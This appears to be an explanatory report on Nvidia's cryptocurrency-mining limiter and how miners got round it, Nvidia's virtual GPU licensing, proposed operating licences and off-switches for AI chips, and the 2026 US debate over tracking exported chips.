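An owner can replace a driver, so a limiter in the driver alone would not have lasted long. Bryan Del Rizzo, a public relations manager at Nvidia, said a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing the limiter. In practice, Nvidia signed its drivers and firmware, and the system checked the signatures, much as secure boot does, so it would reject a driver that a miner had altered.

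The signature proved only that a driver came from Nvidia, so the scheme relied on Nvidia never releasing one without the limiter.

### The driver that lifted the limit

Nvidia released such a driver within three weeks. In March 2021 it gave software developers and members of Microsoft's Windows testing programme a preliminary driver, version 470.05. The German sites HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase found that an RTX 3060 with this driver mined at full speed. Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*).

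Changing the driver raised one test card's mining speed from just under 22 MH/s to just under 42, according to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*. The reviewers reached 50.2 MH/s by running the card's memory faster than normal. They calculated that at this rate a card would earn about $5.35 a day after electricity and pay for itself in 62 days.

Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already uploaded copies elsewhere, as Notebookcheck's *NVIDIA attempts to close the stable door after the horse has bolted* reported. Smith pointed out that the driver had no expiry date, so owners of these cards could keep using it indefinitely.

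The driver lifted the limit only on a computer's main graphics card, and only with a display connected. Any other card slowed down again after a few minutes. The driver also checked the width of the card's data connection to the computer, which is often narrow in machines built for mining. It ran only on Windows, while industrial miners mostly used Linux. bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021) raised the possibility that Nvidia had deliberately lifted the limit for owners of single cards while still restricting large mining operations. Nvidia's own explanation, that it was a mistake, is more likely, since the release embarrassed the company a month after it had called the limiter secure.

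### Later versions and their bypasses

In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR, according to Windows Central's *NVIDIA halves hash rate of RTX 3080, 3070, 3060 Ti*. It also put an updated limiter on new RTX 3060s. The new 3060s were presumably incompatible with the leaked driver, which would otherwise have disabled their limiter too.

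Mining software gradually recovered the lost speed. NBMiner raised the limited cards to about 70 per cent of their full mining speed. On 7 May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced that its software could lift the limit completely on some cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* reported that an RTX 3080 with the limiter reached almost 100 MH/s using this software, which was about the speed of the same model without a limiter.

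The RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080 had a third version of the limiter, which NiceHash's first release did not defeat. A later release brought them to 90 per cent of their full mining rate, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

| Date | What changed | Card | Hash rate before | Hash rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Nvidia's driver 470.05 | RTX 3060 | just under 22 MH/s | just under 42 MH/s |
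| Before May 2022 | NBMiner's partial bypass | Cards with the updated limiter | about 50% of full rate | about 70% |
| May 2022 | NiceHash's full bypass | RTX 3080 Ti | 85–88 MH/s, with earlier bypasses | 117 MH/s |
| May 2022 | NiceHash's partial bypass | RTX 3050 and RTX 3080 12 GB | about 50% of full rate | about 90% |
| Later in 2022 | Nvidia's driver 522.25 | RTX 3080 Ti | about half the later rate | 112 MH/s |

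Some owners saw no improvement from the full bypass, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*, which also warned that some supposed unlocking programs had been malware. Nvidia soon released a driver that restored the limit, but miners could keep using the previous one, as Guru3D's *NVIDIA re enables LHR on its graphics cards with new driver* noted. The cards had no rollback protection to block the older driver.

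Nvidia appears to have ended the restriction itself. btarunr's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* reported, based on one owner's test on Reddit, that driver 522.25 no longer slowed mining. The driver's release notes did not mention the change. By then the limiter had little purpose, because Ethereum no longer used mining.

Opinions differ on whether the limiter helped gamers. According to btarunr, it failed, and only the fall in cryptocurrency prices and Ethereum's switch brought cards back to reasonable prices. Shilov, in *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs*, thought it had somewhat reduced the cards' appeal to miners. Neither gives figures for how many cards went to gamers. But the updated limiter cut miners' output by between a third and a half for about a year. By the time the full bypass arrived, mining had become less profitable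 and card prices were already falling, which suggests that a lock that eventually fails can still be useful if the shortage it addresses ends first.

### The Lapsus$ theft

In late February 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen more than a terabyte of data from Nvidia, including circuit schematics, source code for drivers and firmware, and employees' login details. According to Web3 Is Going Great's *Hackers who stole data from Nvidia demand the chipmaker remove cryptomining limitations* (2022), the group demanded that Nvidia remove the limiter from its 30-series cards, rather than asking for the usual ransom. In a message that the security company Sophos reprinted, the group said it wanted to help the "mining and gaming community" and threatened to publish its folder of hardware data.

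Nvidia refused, and Lapsus$ then leaked the credentials of more than 71,000 employees, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia hackers leak employee credentials*. The group also claimed to be selling a way around the limiter, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia attackers threaten to leak mining-limiter bypass algorithm*, but apparently never published one. The press accounts do not connect the theft with NiceHash's bypass two months later.

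The leak did more damage through two certificates that Nvidia had once used to sign its software. One had expired in 2014 and the other in 2018, but criminals soon used them to sign malware so that it would pass as Nvidia's. IT Pro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* explains that Windows accepts signatures made before a certificate expired so that old drivers keep running. For certificates issued after 29 July 2015, Windows requires a trusted timestamp showing when the signature was made. It does not require one for older certificates, including these two, so it cannot tell whether a signature was made before or after the certificate expired.

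An expiry date is therefore useful only if the device that checks it makes no exceptions, and makers have good reason to allow them for customers with old equipment. Revoking the certificates was also slow. According to Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain*, Microsoft revokes a certificate only after someone finds and reports malware signed with it.

None of these reports suggests that the certificates could fool the check between driver and card.

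### Which failures would also affect a licence

An accidental release like that of driver 470.05 would be just as harmful to a licence that switches a chip on or off. Engineers need firmware without the licence check to test chips. If the maker signs such firmware with its normal key and releases it by mistake, every chip that accepts it will run without a licence. That would be a class break even though nobody had found a flaw. The maker can prevent this by signing test versions with a separate key that the chips on sale do not recognise, or by limiting each test version to the identity numbers of its own engineers' chips. Either measure would probably have made driver 470.05 useless to miners.

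The second problem was that Nvidia's driver had to tell Ethereum mining apart from other work by the calculations involved. A narrow rule would miss mining software that behaved a little differently, while a broad one might slow down games or scientific programs. The limiter left other cryptocurrencies largely alone, and miners first got round it by using the capacity it left idle to mine a second currency alongside Ethereum. An on-off licence would avoid this problem because it does not depend on what the chip is calculating. But a licence that forbade only large AI training runs would raise the same problem, and developers could redesign a forbidden run to look like permitted work.

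It is unclear how much this weakness contributed to the full bypass, because NiceHash did not explain its method, presumably to stop Nvidia from blocking it. The software may have disabled the limiter without evading its mining detection.

The third cause was the financial reward. At Legit Reviews' prices, the difference between 22 and 42 MH/s was worth about $2.28 a day per card before electricity costs. That is a small sum for a gamer, but an operator with 10,000 cards would have gained almost $23,000 a day. A mining software company could also spread the cost of finding a bypass over all its users, who only had to install an update. Unlocking Intel's server features offered no comparable reward.

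The same incentive would be stronger under an on-off licence, because a chip without one would earn nothing, while a card under Nvidia's limiter still earned half its usual income.

### Leases for virtual GPUs

Nvidia's licences for virtual GPUs have a different purpose from the mining limiter and mostly different customers. A company can run its employees' desktops as virtual machines, which are simulated computers on a shared server. Nvidia's software divides one physical card among several virtual machines, so each appears to have its own GPU. The company buys a set of licences, which the virtual machines borrow as needed.

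NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* describes the process:

1. When a virtual machine starts, it asks a licence server for a licence over the network.
2. The server lends it one from the company's pool, by default for 1,440 minutes, or one day. The customer can choose any period from ten minutes to a week.
3. The virtual machine has to renew the licence before this period ends.
4. When the virtual machine shuts down, it returns the licence to the pool.

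Nvidia loses nothing by letting customers choose the loan period, because it sells a fixed number of simultaneous licences and a longer loan only keeps one of them in use for longer. A regulator that used operating licences to control chips would have to set the period itself, because a longer period would delay the effect of refusing to renew.

A virtual machine that cannot get a licence loses performance in stages:

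| Time since start without a licence | Graphics | General computing |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 20 minutes | Full speed | Full speed |
| 20 minutes to 24 hours | No more than 15 frames per second | Slower |
| More than 24 hours | No more than 3 frames per second | Stops |

General computing here means running programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's system for non-graphics calculations. Much AI software needs CUDA. Nvidia already sells software that slows and then stops a GPU's computing when a licence is missing. This need not contradict the company's statements that its chips contain no kill switch, because the restriction is in software that the customer knowingly installs.

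The restriction is also much weaker than one in the chip would be. It depends on the driver inside each virtual machine, which the customer's administrators control and must be trusted not to alter. For some uses Nvidia relies on the contract alone. If several people share one virtual machine to run ordinary office applications, for example, the software enforces a licence for only one of them. Nvidia's customers are mostly companies that it can identify and sue, as VISX could with its laser clinics, so a contract may be enough.

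### Working without a connection

Customers can use a licence server that Nvidia runs in the cloud or install one in their own data centre. A server in the customer's data centre has no connection to Nvidia, so an administrator downloads the licences from Nvidia's website and copies them to it. Since version 15.0, a computer on an isolated network can instead read its licence from a local file. This resembles how offline licensing delivers licences, although here the driver, rather than the chip, checks the file.

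A virtual machine that already has a licence can run for up to a day without the licence server, but one that starts during an outage runs at full speed for only 20 minutes. An outage just before employees arrive in the morning would therefore do the most harm. To reduce the risk, NVIDIA lets customers link up to nine of their own servers. One hands out the licences, and another takes over if the first stops responding, runs out of memory or fails too many requests.

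### Customers' difficulties

Most of the problems in Nvidia's documentation are ordinary faults, and can occur even if the customer has paid for every licence. Nvidia warns that licensing can fail after a driver upgrade or when the network uses a proxy server (a relay for internet traffic). Its control panel can also wrongly report that a licensed machine has no licence. A missing licence can crash programs that were not written to handle that case. NVIDIA's *Luxmark causes a segmentation fault on an unlicensed Linux client* (2026) describes a graphics test that crashes because CUDA is unavailable, and gives the status as "Not an NVIDIA bug".

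A licence can also remain on loan to a virtual desktop that no longer exists. Some companies delete an employee's virtual desktop at the end of the day and create a new one the next morning. If the old desktop is deleted without shutting down properly, it does not return its licence. In *Is it possible to remove a licensed client*, a discussion on Nvidia's developer forum, a customer complained that deleted desktops still held licences and asked how to release them. The answer was to shorten the loan period, and an administrator who blogs as terenceluk (2021) gave similar advice.

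Suppose a company with 100 licences creates 60 new desktops every day without returning the licences from the old ones. With week-long loans, it would run out on the second morning. With one-hour loans, all 60 licences would be free again by the evening, but a server failure would begin to affect working desktops within the hour. Shorter loans therefore waste fewer licences but make the customer depend more on the server.

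Licensing may also fail if customers move to version 18 of the virtual GPU software without first updating their licence server. Since that server update, the licence file on a customer's own server expires three years after download. NVIDIA says the separate file that tells each virtual machine where to find the server lasts 12 years by default. As with the Chromecast's ten-year certificate, the person who installed the file may have left long before it expires.

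## Designs for operating licences on AI chips

Nvidia's licences for virtual GPUs depend on a driver that the customer's own administrators control. Several researchers have proposed putting the licence check in an AI chip's firmware or circuitry instead, so that a chip without a valid licence would stop working even if someone had smuggled it abroad. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), suggested licences that the maker or a regulator would renew periodically. The research institute RAND published a similar idea the same month, and Petrie then designed the simplest version that a chip maker could deliver quickly.

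Petrie's design has not been built. In 2024 Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) still listed on-chip metering and off-switches among the ideas that lack working prototypes. Ansari reviewed published work, so a chip maker may have got further in private.

### The firmware design

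In Petrie's design, a chip accepts a signed licence made for it alone, records the licence's number so that the owner cannot reuse it, and runs until it uses up an allowance of clock cycles. It then halts unless it holds another licence.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they closely track running time, which is easy to specify in a rule. A chip also has several clocks, which it could compare to detect tampering.

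However, a cycle count measures time rather than work, so a chip waiting for data may use up its licence about as fast as one training a model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists other quantities a chip could meter, including energy, arithmetic operations and data sent to memory. These track work more closely, but developers could rearrange a program to use less of whichever quantity the chip meters.

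When a chip is switched off, it loses the remaining allowance on its licence but keeps the record that the licence has been used. An owner who shuts down a chip one day into a week's licence therefore loses the other six days. To save the allowance, the chip would need memory that it could rewrite but the owner could not.

Nvidia's public documentation suggests that its H100 chip already has secure boot and rollback protection. Rollback protection needs some memory that the owner cannot alter, so Petrie concludes that the H100 probably has all the essential features. But it is unclear how much of that memory is free, and the amount determines how often a regulator can issue licences.

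### Licence length and the delay in revoking

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which last about 6.8 days at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The safest way to record used licences is in eFuses, tiny links that a chip can burn through but never restore. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence uses one fuse and a chip's 100 spare fuses have to last five years, each licence must last about 18 days.

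A regulator that wants to stop a chip has to wait for the chip's licences to run out. If the owner has three spare licences, the chip can keep running for three to four licence lengths after the regulator decides to stop it, depending on how much of the current licence is left. The table assumes that the chip runs continuously for five years at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

| Fuses available | Length of each licence | Allowance in cycles | Longest delay with no spare licence | Longest delay with three spares |
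|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 183 days | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ | 183 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 18 days | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ | 18 days | 73 days |
| 269 | 6.8 days | 10¹⁵ | 6.8 days | 27 days |
| 1,826 | 1 day | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1 day | 4 days |

Restarts make the shortage of fuses worse, because the chip needs a new licence each time it loses power. A chip that restarted every two weeks would need at least 130 licences in five years, however long each one lasted. But *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* puts the working life of an AI chip at around three years, over which 100 fuses would allow licences of 11 days.

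A large cluster can do a lot of computing during these delays. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic rate for an H100 in training, a cluster of 100,000 chips would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 6.8 days. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The cluster would reach that figure in just under three days. To prevent a developer from starting and finishing such a training run on its last licence, a regulator would have to issue licences that last less than three days, which would use up more than 600 fuses over five years.

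Petrie's licences also have no end date. An owner who expects to be refused more could save spare licences and use them months later, so the regulator can limit how much more computing the owner does but not when. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which proposes offline licensing for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), gives each licence a budget and an expiry date. That would prevent hoarding, but the chip would need a clock that its owner cannot set back.

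Petrie offers an alternative for chips without suitable memory. Each time the chip starts up, it generates a request containing a random number, and the regulator signs a reply that works only for that request. The chip needs no record of old licences, because an old reply will not match a new random number. But it cannot finish starting up until a reply arrives. After a power cut, a data centre with 100,000 chips would need 100,000 signed replies to resume all its work. Petrie suggests that the regulator sign requests from approved chips automatically.

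### What has to hold for the lock to work

The firmware design depends on five assumptions. Some failures would free one chip, while others would be class breaks.

| Assumption | What happens if it fails | Main defence | Chips affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firmware is genuine | The owner can remove the licence check | Secure boot | All that accept the altered firmware |
| Old firmware no longer runs | The owner can load a release with a weak check or none | Rollback protection, confirmed by attestation | All whose counters still accept that release |
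| Each chip has its own identity | One licence works on many chips | An identity that is very hard to change | All that share or copy an identity |
| The meter is honest | The chip runs beyond its allowance | Several meters that the chip compares | Usually one at a time |
| The signing key is secret | Outsiders can issue licences | Secure storage and several signers | All that accept the key |

An accurate meter is useless if the chip seldom checks it. Petrie would therefore tie the check to operations that the chip must perform often and that an owner would struggle to disable. If the meters' readings differed, the chip would cancel the rest of its licence. This penalises tampering, but a faulty meter would also stop an honest owner's chip.

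Petrie accepts that the firmware design cannot withstand every physical attack, so unlocking each chip has to take a lot of work. If a technician needed a full day to unlock one chip, 40 technicians could unlock 10,000 in a working year. A government would not find that too slow or conspicuous, though a smuggler might.

Petrie recommends that outside researchers test the design to find flaws before an attacker does, and that chip makers pay a reward for each flaw found. These payments would give makers more reason to build the lock well. Petrie worries that they might otherwise keep the lock cheap and avoid inconveniencing their customers.

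### Three kinds of adversary

CNAS distinguishes three settings in which a lock might have to work against attackers. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very keen to avoid being caught. In a covertly adversarial setting, they spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend very large sums and do not care whether they are detected. VISX's laser clinics fit the minimally adversarial description, a smuggling ring behind a front company is covertly adversarial, and a government that has seized a data centre is openly adversarial.

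Firmware might be enough if the chip's owner is unwilling to take much risk. CNAS recommends it only as an extra precaution on exports that a government already intends to allow. The next stage would be tamper-evident chips, which show lasting damage if anyone tries to open or alter them. Periodic inspections could then deter covert tampering, because inspectors could report the damage and the regulator could stop issuing licences. This would not work for chips that have disappeared, or deter someone who does not mind being caught. An openly adversarial setting would call for tamper-proof chips, which CNAS treats as a goal for later generations of hardware.

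Experts disagree about how strong this protection must be. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early proposal published on the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's website, required that even highly sophisticated tampering be unable to bypass the check without permanently destroying the device. Ansari considers this the wrong standard and would require only that tampering be reliably detectable, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear material. That standard is easier to meet and suits a treaty whose members admit inspectors, but it suits export controls less well because a smuggled chip is somewhere inspectors do not expect it to be.

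### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposed a stronger lock for future chips. The firmware design has a single licence check, so an attacker has to defeat only that check. Petrie's design spreads up to 10,000 small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block performs a simple but essential task, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stops when its own allowance runs out. An attacker would have to defeat the locks in most of the blocks without disrupting the tasks the blocks perform.

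Each block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip is switched on. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip's owner passes to the licensing authority. The authority signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring. If the licence is valid, the block raises its allowance. An old licence will not work again because its number will almost certainly not recur. Even if a million chips with 10,000 blocks each received two licences per block every day for five years, the chance that a new number would match any earlier one would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

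Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use less than 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. They would also make an attack like the one on Tesla's computers much harder. That attack made one security processor skip an instruction, but an attacker here would have to do something similar to thousands of separate circuits, each checking its licence at a random moment.

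The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project with $1 billion and good hardware engineers, and the aim is to stop it from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. That budget allows up to $100,000 per chip, so having to modify each chip physically is a real obstacle only if the work is extremely laborious or ruins many of the chips. Requiring thousands of precise alterations per chip might achieve that, but nobody has built the chip and tested this.

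If every block had the same logical error, one method could defeat them all on every chip of that design, so Petrie would mix several types of block on each chip. Some would use other signature methods, including ones meant to resist quantum computers. Others would count their licences in one-time memory instead of relying on random numbers, and about 2,000 bits per block would be enough for daily licences over five years. Another type would use no cryptography and instead check the authority's answers against a large secret stored at the factory.

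Renewals would take more work than in the firmware design, because every block needs its own licence. A data centre with 100,000 chips of 10,000 blocks each would need a billion signatures per renewal. For daily renewals, the authority would have to produce more than 11,000 signatures a second. Petrie estimates that each chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, but at 16 bytes per number, 10,000 blocks would need 160 kilobytes. Operators of isolated data centres might object to sending out even 10 kilobytes, because secret information could be hidden in data that looks random.

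A random number also doesn't show which chip produced it, so an approved owner could submit requests from somebody else's smuggled chips along with its own. The authority would have to identify each chip separately by attestation, or limit each owner to the number of licences its known chips need.

### A guard processor in a sealed case

In 2025, Petrie and colleagues proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. They would seal the AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions to or from the AI chip would pass through this processor. If someone tried to open the case, sensors would trigger a response that erased the device's secret keys and could also make the AI chip burn many of its own fuses, permanently disabling it.

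Because the guarantee processor can inspect the work, a licence could cover particular activities. An owner might run ordinary programs freely and need permission only for a very large training run. The authority could also require a developer to pass a safety audit before granting it. The firmware design would stop harmless work, such as weather forecasting, as well as dangerous AI training.

The guarantee processor can check only the computation, and the same computation can serve different purposes. In an example from Petrie and colleagues, an AI system looks for weaknesses in software, and the chip cannot determine whether the user means to repair or exploit them. *Resourced Authority* accordingly proposes that the hardware measure how much computing an agent uses and stop it at a fixed limit, while people decide whether the agent has done harm and deserves another licence.

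Petrie and colleagues also propose basic uses that would always be available, which they compare to a bill of rights. A chip whose licence had expired might still work in a small cluster or run a particular model that the authorities had approved as safe. This would limit both the damage from a late renewal and the power of whoever grants licences. But the authorities could not easily correct a mistake in these permanent permissions, since an owner who benefited from the mistake could refuse the update.

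The sealed case may also cause problems. AI chips produce a lot of heat, which has to escape through the case, and technicians would find it harder to reach a broken part. If each case raised one false alarm every hundred years, a data centre with 100,000 cases would have almost three false alarms a day. Erasing the chip's keys each time would be a nuisance, and destroying the chip would be expensive.

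Ansari adds that the guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has yet published how much it would slow a chip down by handling all its traffic. However, the processor is easier to protect physically than thousands of exposed blocks. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the same study, suggests certifying it much as modules that protect secret keys are certified under FIPS 140-3, an American standard.

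### Slowing a chip down instead of stopping it

A chip that loses its licence can be restricted rather than stopped completely. According to Ansari, RAND's version of offline licensing would reduce the chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* also allows for partial restrictions, for example on how fast the chip can move data to and from memory.

Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, tested restrictions of this kind in a simulation of Nvidia's A100 chip. They restricted parts of the chip's memory system in stages while running calculations typical of language models. Cutting one shared memory to an eighth of its size slowed the reading of a user's prompt by 80 per cent but hardly affected the writing of the answer. Making the same memory eight times slower to respond mainly slowed the writing.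 A regulator that wanted to slow both would need to combine restrictions.

The simulated chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 cycles, less than a ten-thousandth of a second. The extra circuitry was small, at under about 10,000 one-bit memory cells. But the work was only a simulation, and it covered running AI models, not training them. It also assumed that nobody could alter the chip's circuits, though an owner of smuggled chips would try to.

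An 80 per cent cut is also a weak penalty for a large owner, who could offset it with five times as many chips. RAND's limit of 1 per cent would require a hundred times as many. The 80 per cent cut might be more useful as a warning, applied for a few days after a licence expires so that an honest owner has time to fix a failed renewal.

Ma and colleagues leave open what would trigger the slowdown. One of their options is a signed message from a trusted authority, but they acknowledge that an attacker may try to block it. An expiring licence would avoid this problem, because the chip would slow down unless the licence was renewed.

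### Who signs the licences

CNAS would let either the manufacturer or a regulator renew licences. Petrie would rather manufacturers did not decide, because they have a commercial interest in approving their own customers and might fear bad publicity if they refused. Under the 2024 design, the regulator would approve and sign licences, and the manufacturer would only deliver the files from its existing servers. This would prevent the manufacturer from approving anyone by mistake and spare the regulator from running a large delivery service.

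A single regulator could still abuse its power, lose its key or have it stolen. Several authorities could instead share the power to issue licences, with the chip accepting a licence only if enough of them had signed it, as under Petrie's two-thirds rule. Petrie and colleagues mention that a group of governments could require a signature from any one of them, from a majority or from all. *Resourced Authority* would let a regulator, an independent keeper or a group of representatives hold the key.

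The rule affects how easily someone can forge licences and how likely renewals are to fail. The last column of the table assumes that each signer is unavailable 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

| Signatures required | Keys a thief would need | Signers whose refusal or failure blocks a licence | Share of the time that renewals would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signer only | 1 | 1 | 1% |
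| Any one of three | 1 | 3 | 0.0001% |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 | 0.03% |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 3% |

Requiring two of three signatures is a reasonable compromise, because a thief would need two signers' keys to forge a licence, and no single signer can block one. If the signers are governments, an owner also cannot get a licence from one friendly government alone. But two governments acting together could shut down every chip in the third country. Smaller countries that own chips but have no vote would be in an even weaker position, and Ansari expects many states to reject any system that lets foreigners disable their hardware.

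Sharing the licensing key achieves little if the manufacturer alone can sign new firmware, because it could still replace the key. For flexHEGs, Petrie and colleagues would also require several states to approve changes to the rules. The embedded off-switches avoid the problem because their public key is built into the wiring, so updates cannot change it. But if the matching private key is stolen, nobody can replace the public key in chips already sold. Petrie proposes a different key for each batch of chips, so that a theft would affect only one batch. If the authority lost a batch's private key and every backup, the chips in that batch would eventually stop working permanently.

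Ansari rates joint control of training runs as speculative, the lowest of four levels of readiness, and knows of no prototype. The difficulty is more organisational than mathematical. The governments would have to agree on who may sign, how long to wait for a signer that does not answer, and how to protect the signing keys. These keys are harder to protect than keys kept in a safe because they must be on a computer that automatically signs thousands of licences a second.

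### Time, cost and readiness

The more secure designs would also take longer to develop:

| Design | Authors' estimate of development time | Ansari's view of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Licence check in firmware | 3 months for a proof of concept, 6 for a more robust version, use possible within a year | Near-term if it builds on existing security features, but needs research to resist a state |
| CNAS's hardened security module | 18 months to 4 years | Needs research |
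| Embedded off-switches | Years to design and make, longer to replace older chips | Needs research |
| FlexHEGs | Several years | Needs research |

Ansari adds that CNAS expected it to take another four years for enough chips to have the hardware. These estimates are not independent. Petrie proposed the firmware design and the off-switches, led the flexHEG study and co-wrote *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms*. Ansari is outside that group but relies largely on its publications. A manufacturer's estimate would be worth more, since only the manufacturer knows how its chips work inside.

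The cost is just as uncertain. Petrie measures how much chip area the off-switches take up, which leaves out the engineers' time and the risk that a faulty block disables a customer's chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* predicts that the added cost will be a small percentage of the price because AI chips are already expensive, but gives no figure.

Meanwhile, makers keep selling chips without these locks. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that such chips will make up a significant part of the world's computing power for a long time, even if every new chip has a lock. Petrie's 2025 paper cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, it would grow about 3.5 times during an 18-month programme to develop the locks and 28 times during a four-year one, so the slower programme would leave eight times as much unlocked computing power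 in use. If every chip sold after that had a lock, the unlocked ones would provide half of all computing power ten months later and about 4 per cent after four years. They would still be able to do as much as before, though, which could be enough for a dangerous project.

Only the firmware design could work on chips that owners already have, and only if the owners install the update. Petrie suggests that governments make the update compulsory or, where they cannot, a condition of buying more chips. Manufacturers could also make it a condition of the warranty. Neither condition would persuade someone with smuggled chips to install it.

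## The dispute over tracking and disabling AI chips

By early December 2026, the United States Congress was close to requiring exported AI chips to have some way of showing whether smugglers had diverted them. None of the chip bills it was considering would disable a chip. People often confuse tracking with disabling, and both Nvidia and the Chinese government have responded to tracking proposals by objecting to kill switches or backdoors (hidden ways into a system).

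The debate involves three separate powers. Someone who knows where a chip is can investigate its owner or refuse to sell them more chips, but the chip keeps running. A licensing authority can stop a chip by declining to renew its operating licence, but only once its current licences run out. Remote disabling would stop the chip at once, provided the command reached it.

| Measure | Shows where a chip is | Can withhold permission to run | Can stop a chip at once | Position in early December 2026 |
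|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Yes, by tracking or inspection | No | No | Leaders agreed to add it to the defence bill, not yet law |
| Representative Bill Foster's plan for 2027 | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | Announced, no published text |
| Commerce Department rule | No | By law only, without a lock | No | In force since 19 November |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Yes, for enrolled chips | No | No | Nvidia will require some foreign cloud providers to use it |

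### What the Chip Security Act would require

Smuggling usually starts with a legal sale. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described the pattern in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips, someone relabels and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. A shipment may contain a handful of chips or 10,000.

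Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to deal with this. Eight House members from both parties introduced their version on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The act originally allowed 180 days to put the requirement into effect, but the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allows a year.

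*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the act's March text, under which the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must reliably show whether the chip has gone illegally to a forbidden destination. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the department decides which kinds are acceptable. The options include location verification by signal and periodic audits at the customer's site. Infobae also lists sworn statements by companies as an option.

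The department could therefore implement what the press calls a tracking law without tracking any chips. The bill also requires reliable verification only as far as practicable, using techniques feasible on the date it becomes law, so the department could accept a weak mechanism. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random. An operator who knew when the inspectors were coming could move chips in or out beforehand. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points out that audits have the advantage of working in data centres with no outside connection.

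Chip makers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard. Under the March wording, the act would cover chips already abroad only when someone moved them again.

The bill's best chance of passing is as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures. People familiar with the talks told her the bills had changed very little. Both chambers still had to vote on the package.

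### How a reply shows where a chip is

The usual proposal for locating an AI chip is to measure how long it takes to answer a message from a landmark, which is a server at a known place. The chip signs its reply with a private key installed at the factory. Satellite positioning does not suit AI chips, because the signals are too weak inside a data centre and easy to fake.

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal can go faster. If the reply arrives 5 milliseconds after the landmark sent its message, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. Hong Kong is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip that replies that quickly to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur cannot be in Hong Kong.

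An owner can slow a chip's reply but cannot speed it up, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near, while a slow one may come from a distant chip or only from a busy network. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, cables seldom run straight, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. These delays make the chip look further away than it is, so the landmarks have to be close to the data centres they check.

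According to Transformer, IAPS estimated that this would take 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used Google's existing cloud servers, which suggests the cost could be lower. Researchers at IAPS also thought the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September 2026 that signals were the cheapest of the options in the bill. MIT Technology Review itself considered signals the hardest to evade.

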